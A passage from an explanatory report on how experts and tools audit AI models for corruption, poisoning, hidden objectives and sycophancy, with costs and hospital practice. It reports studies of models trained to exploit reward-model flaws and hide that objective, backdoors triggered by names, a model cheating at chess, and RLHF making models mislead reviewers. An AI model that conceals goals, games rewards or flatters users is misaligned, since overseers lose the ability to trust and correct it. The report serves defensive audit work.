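The same limit affects the researchers' attempts to repair the models. They tried adding a safety instruction to the prompt, supplying relevant medical abstracts, and further training a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful content in human review. But the supplement mentions only 30 prompts for the test with abstracts, and a review that small could easily have missed a modest improvement.

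### The knowledge-graph check

Alber and colleagues also built an automatic check, which caught 91.9% of harmful passages. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug may treat which disease. Theirs contains 416,302 relationships among 21,706 medical concepts, which an algorithm compiled from published papers. GPT-4 breaks a passage into statements of the same form, and the software looks for the closest match to each one in the graph. If the graph doesn't contain the relationship, the software treats the statement as false. A negative statement, such as the claim that aspirin does not treat a bleeding stroke, passes if the graph doesn't contain the relationship it denies.

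The check's catch rate of 91.9% is far higher than the 44% in *EduPanel*, but the check also raised many more false alarms. The supplement gives its precision, the share of flagged passages that were really harmful, as 80.3%. For every 100 harmful passages, it therefore flagged 92 of them and about 23 harmless ones. It was right about 78.1% of all passages, which implies that the test contained about 40 harmless passages for every 100 harmful ones, so the check flagged about 56% of the harmless passages.

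The high share of harmful passages also makes the published F1 score of 85.7% less impressive. Software that flagged every passage in that test would have scored about 83%. In ordinary use, harmful passages would be much rarer. If they made up 5% of 1,000 passages, the check would flag 46 of the 50 harmful ones and more than 500 of the 950 others.

A change is easier to detect when the gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate is larger, because the rejection rate then rises more when a model gets worse. The gap is about 35 percentage points for the knowledge-graph check and 34 for the experts in *EduPanel*. The tasks were too different to show which is better, but comparing 91.9% with 44% clearly makes the graph's advantage look much larger than it is. An audit could use the check to flag passages for more intensive sampling. False alarms would then take up less of the experts'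 time, since they would read only some of the flagged passages.

### Audits for a hidden objective

Reading a model's outputs may not be enough to detect a hidden objective. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate a language model that colleagues had given a hidden objective, without telling the teams what the objective was. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, one of the flaws involved naming Python variables in a style that most programmers avoid.

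According to chrisg777's summary in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model was first trained on synthetic documents describing 52 of these flaws, then on examples that exploited 47 of them. Later training rewarded it for exploiting the flaws and penalised it for revealing its objective. The other five flaws served as a test. If the model exploited those too, after training only on descriptions of them, it had probably learned a general aim of scoring well with the reward model rather than just 47 separate habits.

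Three of the four teams identified the objective. All three had access to the model's weights (its internal numbers) and samples of its training data, and two also had interpretability tools, which help researchers examine what happens inside a model. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages and read its replies, much like an outside expert who reviews outputs. One team's failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible with that access, but a Python programmer, for example, could have noticed the odd variable names without knowing why the model used them.

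The auditors were specialists in AI, not in a subject on which the model gave bad advice, so the result is not a catch rate for domain experts. It tells us more about the later stage of an audit, when investigators look for the cause of a pattern. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* supports this, reporting that when AI agents repeated the audit, interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. Newer tools may reduce the need for training data. A paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and AI agents using it could succeed in a similar test without seeing the training data.

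One model is too few to estimate a success rate, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained half of the models on conversations that displayed the behaviour and half on documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent could make ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

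Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. Whether it found others depended on what it asked. It identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts of longer conversations from another auditing program, it found the deference in 41 runs and the concern for animals in only 37.

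The best tool raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. It uses a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents, where the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time. The overall rate implies that it succeeded only about 31% of the time on models trained on example conversations. That is discouraging for audits of corrupted fine-tuning, because the corruption usually comes through examples. Tools that look inside the model did worse overall than the best methods based on its outputs.

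A stronger investigator would probably do better, but the test was also generous in allowing ten guesses per run. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The main lesson for an expert audit is that the choice of questions can matter as much as the skill of whoever reads the answers.

### The GPT-4o update

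The best-documented case outside experiments is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Some expert testers had found it slightly off before its release, and OpenAI has described how it came to overrule their warning.

OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It ran automatic tests of each candidate's skills, such as mathematics and coding, as well as separate safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The expert testers also spent time talking with the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". They judged whether its answers felt helpful and respectful, and whether they fitted the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. These testers were experts in the relevant subject because the defect was in the model's behaviour.

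The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. None of the testers explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the combined model's tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it, and the company's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of that process.

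OpenAI gave more weight to its numbers than to the testers' impressions, but the user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model trained to earn users' approval will do well in a trial that measures it. The testers were less exposed to this problem because they compared the model with a written standard that discourages sycophancy.

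Within two days of the release, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' judgments block a release even when the model scores well on quantitative tests.

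Counting this as a catch would be too generous, because the testers noticed a difference but did not identify the defect. A record of their verdicts on each earlier release would have helped the company judge how much weight to give their warning. Specific questions, such as whether the model agreed with users who were wrong, might also have helped, because a general impression is easy to overrule.

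### Results compared

In the table, "not tested" means that the reviewers had no sound model on which to raise a false alarm.

| Study | Type of defect | Reviewers | Catch rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Altered AI scores for teaching videos | 12 experts with teaching experience | 44% | 10% |
| *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | False texts among medical documents | 2 medical PhD candidates | Not given; F1 of 0.09 with 1% poisoned, 0.49 with 10% | Not given |
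| Alber and colleagues, human review | Training on medical misinformation | People reading hundreds of passages | Unknown; 4.8 points more harmful content at the lowest dose | Unknown |
| Alber and colleagues, knowledge graph | Training on medical misinformation | Automatic check | 91.9% | About 56%, calculated from the published figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 audit | Hidden objective | 4 teams of AI researchers | 3 of 4 teams | Not tested |
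| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours | AI agent | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Not tested |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Sycophancy from reward signals | In-house expert testers | Some felt the model was off; none named the defect | Unknown |

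## Defects that expert review misses

When experts reject only 44% of the wrong answers they see, auditors can compensate by having them review more answers. Extra reviews don't help if the defect never appears in the reviewed cases, and they help much less if the experts make the same mistakes as the model or find its wrong answers convincing.

### Triggers absent from the reviewed cases

If a backdoor's trigger occurs in none of the cases that auditors can draw, no number of reviews will reveal the defect.

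A trigger can be common in ordinary use and still be absent from an audit. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A second model, which learned from the first, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. Suppose a hospital's model had a backdoor like this, and the hospital removed patients' names before running the audit. The trigger would be in about half of the real records but none of the reviewed ones. Auditors should therefore run the model on complete inputs and remove identifying details only from what the experts read.

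A backdoor that works only some of the time is harder to find. If a trigger occurs in one case in 1,000 and causes an error 23.5% of the time, and experts catch 44% of those errors, auditors would need to review about 29,000 randomly chosen cases for a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

Auditors who suspect a particular feature can use contrast pairs to add it to the reviewed cases, and a close guess can be enough. The French backdoor also responded to female names that the first model had not trained on (20.2% of prompts) and to prompts in a new format (17.3%). An arbitrary phrase might have no such near matches, and auditors would then have to guess the phrase itself.

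Automatic monitors can cover outputs that no expert reads. One type is a probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a behaviour. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a probe that scores 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model with a planted backdoor for writing flawed programs. The same method did no better than guessing on misleading errors that nobody had planted, so a probe that works on one defect may miss another.

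### Errors that experts and the model share

An expert who makes the same mistake as the model will usually accept its wrong answer. In October 2026, Amoei and colleagues proposed that hospitals check for these shared mistakes before adopting a model. They did not measure them themselves and know of no published count from a hospital's own cases.

In the audit, clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan before they see the model's answer. Evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both sets of answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. For each kind of case, they then compare how often both were wrong with the rate expected if the errors were independent.

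In Amoei and colleagues' example of 1,000 cases, shared errors were 2.1 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. The researchers suggest rejecting a model if this ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2, with a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. A hospital could also restrict the model to types of cases where the overlap is low.

An audit of 1,000 cases would rarely be large enough to pass a model, however. Even a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would share about seven errors in 1,000 cases, and they would have to share two or fewer to pass. They would pass only 3% of audits of that size, and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases.

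Clinicians may defer to the model once they work with it, so evaluators would repeat the audit while clinicians are using the model. They would also repeat it after every major update, because an update can make the model more accurate overall while a larger share of its remaining errors falls in cases that clinicians also get wrong.

People may be a better check than more AI. Amoei and colleagues report that Zöller, Berger and colleagues compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), and found that the physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. But people who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more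 often than expected by chance.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected the counts needed to calculate overlap, although they had a different purpose. They asked 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA. The published figures imply these counts for the physicians' first answers:

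| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong | 171 | 44 |

The physician and CORA were both wrong in 6.0% of the 736 decisions, compared with the 3.7% expected if their errors were independent. The ratio of 1.6 is above the suggested limit, but the estimate is less certain than it would be with 736 separate cases, because several physicians answered the same questions. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and in nearly half of those the physician had also answered incorrectly on their own. In some of these decisions, the two may have chosen different wrong answers, which an auditor would still see as a disagreement.

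Expert and AI errors can overlap much more on the hardest cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems each diagnosed 150 primary care cases, and all five got the main diagnosis wrong in eight cases. In seven of those eight, every physician who answered was wrong too. Physicians were right about 57% of the time overall, so if their errors had been unrelated to the systems' errors, we would expect them to miss three or four of the eight at most.

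Comparing several models would have exposed more of the errors. Doctorina, the clinical system in that study, was wrong in 27 cases, and at least one of the general language models was right in 19 of them.

The weak point of any overlap audit is its reference standard. If other clinicians set it, a mistake common in the profession becomes the right answer, and when the expert and the model both make that mistake, the audit counts both as correct.

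### Automation bias

Experts may also accept a wrong answer they would have rejected working alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

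The other experiment is closer to the pneumonia example, because the AI failed to flag a disease that was there. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Both experiments included far more AI errors than readers would meet in practice, and no patient's care depended on the readings, so the size of the effect could be quite different in real screening.

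The same problem occurs with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues (2026), reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

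Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered ones (adjusted difference 14.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

The trial does not show how many errors the physicians would have caught in an audit. No group worked without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. But the averages seem to include the three cases where both groups received sound advice, so the difference on the altered cases was probably larger. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

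Having experts record their own answer before they see the model's takes longer but offers the best protection against experts adopting the model's errors. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians began with the right answer in 48 decisions where CORA was wrong. After they saw CORA's answer, they kept theirs in only 31. An auditor who used only the final answers would have missed about a third of the disagreements that pointed to a real error in the model.

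Sources and explanations don't reliably protect experts from wrong AI advice. When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and physicians who found the answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. Hiding that an answer came from AI probably wouldn't help either. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar degree whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

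The model should also answer without seeing the expert's judgment. Amoei and colleagues describe 58 cases from a trial by Everett and colleagues. In these cases, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first.

Even experts who answer before seeing the model's answer may have lost some skill by using AI in their daily work. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists in Poland who looked for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI entered routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so differences between the patients in each period could explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, reviewers who rarely use AI would be a useful comparison group, especially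 where disagreement has fallen over time, as it did at one of the FAMOS sites.

### Answers trained to win approval

Training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. When the reward depends on people's approval, a wrong answer that persuades them gets the same reward as a right one.

Wen and colleagues tested this effect in 2024. They had 35 people judge a model's answers about long stories, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judge programs, with ten minutes per program. Training with a reward based on ordinary users' preferences barely changed the accuracy of the story answers, but reviewers accepted 70.2% of the wrong ones, up from 46.7%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

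A change of this size could hide a serious decline in the model from an audit. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers accept 46.7% of wrong answers, they correctly reject 5.3% of its outputs. If the error rate then rises by half, to 15%, and reviewers start accepting 70.2% of wrong answers, they correctly reject only 4.5% of outputs.

Later work casts doubt on how Wen and colleagues got their result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly. It also never gave the reward model the stories. In one of the two story setups, Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not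 repeat the human review or retrain the programming model.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that many developers also shorten texts in training, and that it withheld the stories from the reward model because real reviewers lack the time to check long documents.

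The human results still show that reviewers can become much worse at recognising a model's errors. They are weak evidence that normal training on approval has this effect, because a model that cannot find the right answer can learn little except how to sound correct. But auditors do look for badly built rewards, and the one in this case produced answers that reviewers found harder to reject.

Other studies without the same flaws support parts of the concern. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises research in which training five models to sound warmer raised their error rates on consequential tasks by 10–30 percentage points. In separate experiments, people preferred and trusted assistants that validated them. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators tended to fill gaps in fluent answers themselves and had trouble noticing contradictions. None of these studies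 measured how often specialists miss errors from a model trained on approval.

Learning which answers were right can help people resist an AI that argues for wrong ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time and one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, so participants could not tell the reliable AI from the unreliable one. The first experiment used psychology students, and experts would probably do better in their own field.

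Conversations with the AI were also much more persuasive than its answer alone. Auditors could reduce this influence by having experts judge fixed outputs instead of talking to the model. They should also give experts the original documents and enough time to check them.

Developers can try to change the model instead. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes labeling the training data with how strict the evaluator is, so that the model can learn to behave differently for a strict one. On average, this cut the rate at which the model wrongly agreed with users from 47.9% to 21.6%, but three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement.

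### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experts who search the training data for the cause of a defect may find that every example looks harmless. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data the teacher wrote, even though the data has nothing to do with the trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference passed only between models built from the same base model.

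The trait may still be obvious in the student's answers, so experts who review outputs could notice it. Tracing it to the training data is much harder, because they have no wrong label to correct and no suspicious passage to remove.

Later experiments extended the finding beyond simple preferences. The French backdoor passed from the first model to the second through number sequences that contained no names and no French, though the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, not just from the numbers it wrote. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences also pass through accurate paraphrases of ordinary text. It reports about the same effect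 when the text contradicts the preference as when the text is unrelated to it.

However, subliminal learning may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and needs less computing power. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA in their experiments, so their results don't contradict this.

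The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. After training on data from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourites when its instructions were the same as in training. With no instructions, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. An audit could therefore miss a trait that users encounter if its instructions differ from those in real use.

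Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to find such a trait without knowing what it is. They have the teacher write several datasets for different tasks, then train a separate copy of the student's base model on each. The changes in the copies' parameters should include the trait in nearly equal amounts, while the changes related to each task should vary. Their estimate of the trait's direction is:

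û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters, and S measures how the changes vary and move together across datasets. Multiplying by the inverse of S favours directions in which the parameters change consistently, and dividing the result by its length leaves only a direction.

For example, suppose four copies change by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 in the trait's direction and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 in the direction of a useful skill. The average change is five times larger for the skill, but the variance is 0.01 for the trait and 9 for the skill. Because the two changes are uncorrelated, the method divides each average by its variance. This gives 100 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the trait is now much larger.

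Auditors can then exaggerate the model's change in that direction and have experts read its answers. In the experiments, a model with an exaggerated preference for an animal mentioned the animal in answers on other subjects. Egan and colleagues also removed the direction from the model, which suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

The method always returns a direction, even when no trait exists, so someone has to interpret it. The method can fail if the trait varies a lot between datasets or helps with the tasks themselves. Egan and colleagues consider the first failure mostly harmless, since a trait that transfers erratically is unlikely to affect the student reliably. That argument is less reassuring for a local defect, which could be absent from most tasks and still dangerous in one. Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences, not on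 medical errors or backdoors.

A simpler precaution is to record which model wrote each part of the training data and have experts review that model directly. They may still miss a trait that the model shows only in unusual circumstances.

### When the expert is wrong

A good model will often be right when an expert rejects its answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was right in 171 (78%) of the 219 decisions where only one side was right. In the primary care study, Doctorina's leading diagnosis was right in 80.0% of the 15 most complex cases, compared with 36.7% for physicians. In another trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians with ordinary reference tools scored 74%.

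An improvement in a model can look like corruption. If a new version stops making an error that affected four of every 100 cases, and the experts still make that error, disagreement rises by four percentage points. Adding experts may not resolve the disagreement, because they could all have learned the same mistaken rule or read the same false source.

Later outcomes can settle some disputes without relying on anyone's opinion. In breast screening, researchers count interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. The Swedish MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with standard reading. This supports the AI's safety overall, but interval cancers are so rare that the result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. A defect in the AI that affected only a small group of women could easily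 go unnoticed.

Comparing a model's outputs with outcomes can reveal faults that experts miss in daily use. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then compared its alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall error rate hard to judge.

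Obermeyer and colleagues used health records to find a flaw in how a commercial algorithm was trained. The algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who looked at individual risk scores would have had little reason to suspect that cost was the wrong training label.

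In some fields, experts can test an answer directly. The students in Wen and colleagues' study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, while the dataset supplied about 34, and some faulty programs passed the students' tests but failed the dataset's. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, but an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Laboratory experiments can settle some scientific disputes if they test the disputed claim and not just something related to it.

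Much professional advice can't be tested this way. If a doctor rejects the treatment a model recommends, gives another, and the patient recovers, the doctor's treatment may have worked, but the recovery doesn't show what the model's would have done. Auditors can look at patients who received the model's treatment elsewhere, but those patients may have been healthier or sicker to begin with. Auditors may have to leave such disputes unresolved.

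## What expert review costs and when to act on it

If a hospital network's model handles 10,000 cases a day and experts normally disagree with it on 16.4% of them, there are 1,640 disputes a day. If another expert spends five minutes on each, settling them takes about 137 hours, a full day's work for 17 people. This assumes that clinicians already record their own answers as part of their job. Paying experts to judge all 10,000 cases first would add 833 hours a day.

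Reviewing an audit sample takes far less time. If experts never miss an error, 598 cases are enough to catch a defect in 0.5% of outputs, and reviewing them takes about 50 hours. If experts catch only 44% of errors, they need to review 1,361 cases, which takes 113 hours, or just over two hours a week for a year.

A disagreement rate of about 16% is realistic for some tasks. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, consultants and an AI tool agreed on 84.1% of readings. The AI was right in 174 of the 319 disagreements.

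The workload also depends on what counts as a disagreement. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI tool's findings with radiologists' reports on 650 scans. On 84% of the scans, the two differed about the presence, number, size or location of nodules (small spots in the lung). On only 52% did they differ about a nodule that needed action. At 10,000 cases a day, adjudication would take 700 hours under the broader definition and 436 under the narrower one.

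A chest specialist reviewed the disputed scans and agreed with the original report on all but two. Nearly all of that work made no difference to patient care, but in an audit the specialist's findings would be strong evidence against the AI tool, provided the specialist didn't know which reading was the tool's.

### Pay for specialist reviewers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts the median wage of radiologists at $202 an hour in May 2025. Mean wages were $137 for pathologists and $89 for lawyers. Employers also pay for benefits and overheads.

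Companies that recruit experts to train and grade AI models advertise rates both above and below these. Outlier AI's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) offers up to $120 an hour, while Mercor's *Interventional Radiologist* listing offers $180 to $400. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advertised rate for medical and nursing work on 4 December 2026 ranged from $37 an hour on one platform to $180 on another. Differences in qualifications and country probably explain some of that gap. For lawyers, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys. Such rates are exceptional, since Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour across all its experts.

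| Work | Expert hours | At $120 an hour | At $200 an hour | At $400 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle one day's 1,640 disputes | 137 | $16,400 | $27,300 | $54,700 |
| Review 598 audit cases | 50 | $6,000 | $10,000 | $19,900 |
| Review 1,361 audit cases | 113 | $13,600 | $22,700 | $45,400 |

At $200 an hour, settling every dispute would cost about $10 million a year, while one audit of 1,361 cases would cost less than $23,000.

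Five minutes is probably enough time for an expert to review most chest X-rays, but not a legal brief. If each of 598 briefs took an attorney an hour at $400, the reviews would cost about $239,000. Shortening the reviews may cost more than it saves, because hurried experts will probably miss more errors and the audit will then need more cases.

### Adjudication, delay, privacy and records

The 598-case audit would produce about 98 disagreements at the normal rate, and settling them would add eight hours. Repeating 60 cases to check the experts' consistency would add another five, bringing the total to about 63 hours, or $12,600 at $200 an hour. Having two experts judge every case would add another 50 hours.

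Ten experts could do this work in a day if they were available. Mercor's projects start at short notice, so it keeps a pool of physicians whose licences it has already checked. Its *Radiology Expert is no longer accepting applications* page directs applicants to that pool and lists a rate of $115 to $150 an hour. A hospital could keep a similar list so that it doesn't have to recruit experts after an alarm.

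However, outside reviewers raise a privacy problem. Mercor tells contractors on the same page that their work won't involve confidential information from any institution, which seems to rule out identifiable patient records. A hospital would have to use its own staff, arrange secure access, or remove identifying details from what the reviewers see and check that none remain.

Recording the verdicts on 598 cases takes another ten hours at one minute each, though a clerk could do much of this. The hospital also has to decide how long to keep the data. The FAMOS researchers lost one site's raw data to a 30-day deletion rule, and an auditor who lost the disputed cases that way could not trace what caused the disagreements.

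### What hospitals do now

The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that they run more than 10,000 times a week, and that about four-fifths of those runs are by one algorithm that measures body composition. Software sends daily alerts about technical failures. Each week, staff look at charts of how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether the scans or patients had changed. Each algorithm also has a yearly review that includes feedback from its users.

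Only some of this review could support an expert audit. Radiologists use a special viewer to accept the results of four algorithms, reject them or send them back for correction, and imaging specialists correct the output of four others. Staff also look at the results of the remaining nine, but no system formally records their verdicts.

The problems that Cook and colleagues describe were mostly technical. Two algorithms stopped receiving scans, one after someone changed the scans' labels and the other after the hospital's computer systems changed. The hospital retired the second because it already had an alternative. A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on scans from a new type of scanner. Reports of these failures seemed unrelated until the team looked at them together in the yearly review and found the common cause, very large images and thin slices.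 This is encouraging for looking for patterns across reports, but these algorithms produced no output when they failed. An algorithm with corrupted training would keep producing output, so every run would count as a technical success.

Cook and colleagues don't report how many staff hours the monitoring takes. The only times they give are for the artery algorithm, where the median turnaround was 19 minutes when it worked and 44 minutes when specialists had to start from scratch.

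Many hospitals had less in place in 2024. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists between April and June of that year. Ten were not monitoring their AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, usually before the AI was in full use. The interviewers looked for people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so other hospitals may have been doing even less. More hospitals may have started monitoring since then.

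The radiologists' most common complaint was a lack of time and money. One had done the work unpaid, without even getting the time recognised. Chow and colleagues don't give the hours involved either. Other obstacles would directly weaken an expert audit:

- Some hospitals gave radiologists a button to record whether they agreed with the AI, but not everyone used it, and those who did often recorded only the errors. A disagreement rate from such clicks means little, whereas an audit sample fixes in advance which cases need a verdict.
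- Scan records often lacked details such as ethnicity, so a defect limited to one group would be hard to find.
- Approval to share data with vendors was slow, and one radiologist's vendor had provided no way to report problems.

*Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes monitoring as a recurring service and warns that treating it as ordinary IT overhead can hide whether staff have time to do it without neglecting other work. A hospital that starts an audit should therefore make the review hours a formal part of people's jobs.

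### When AI graders can replace expert reviews

An AI grade can cost a thousandth as much as an expert's verdict, so the obvious way to save money is to have the grader score every case and experts check a random sample. The experts' verdicts then correct the grader's average error. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the share of cases that experts should check to get the most precise estimate for a given budget:

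share = √[(a/b) × M / (V − M)]

Here a is the cost of an AI grade and b is the cost of an expert's verdict. M is the average squared difference between the AI grade and the expert's verdict, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the share of cases where they differ. V is the variance of the experts' verdicts.

Suppose an expert's verdict costs $17 and an AI grade costs 1.7 cents. Experts reject 20% of outputs, so V is 0.16, and the grader differs from them on 10% of cases. Experts should then check √(0.001 × 0.10/0.06), or about 4% of cases. Although the grader is almost free, the combination still costs about 66% as much as using experts alone for the same precision, because most of the money goes on expert checks to correct the grader's mistakes. If the grader differed from the experts on only 5% of cases, the saving would rise from about a third to about two-thirds.

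When M is close to or larger than V, which can easily happen when errors are rare, the grader doesn't help and experts should judge every case.

Where some cases are harder than others, Angelopoulos and colleagues also send every case above a certain level of uncertainty to an expert.

Auditors can measure M only by having experts and the grader judge the same cases. They need to measure it again whenever the model, the grader or the mix of cases changes, since a grader that caught the old model's errors may miss a new kind. If the grader was trained on the same corrupted data as the model, it may approve exactly the outputs that experts would reject, and the model's scores will stay high while its outputs get worse.

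The formula's 4% sample may be too small to reveal such a shared defect. In a pool of 10,000 outputs, experts would check about 400. If the defect affects 0.5% of outputs and experts catch 44% of the affected ones they see, they have only a 59% chance of catching at least one. Adding graders from other developers may not help much, because the nine in Kohli's test provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

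AI graders are therefore best suited to common errors with clear criteria, on topics where experts have recently confirmed the graders' scores. Experts should still review a random sample large enough to detect the smallest defect that matters. They should also review any group of cases where a mistake could cause serious harm.

### A rule for holding or withdrawing a model

After an alarm, the people in charge have to choose between leaving the model in use and stopping it while they investigate. A simple rule is to hold or withdraw it when:

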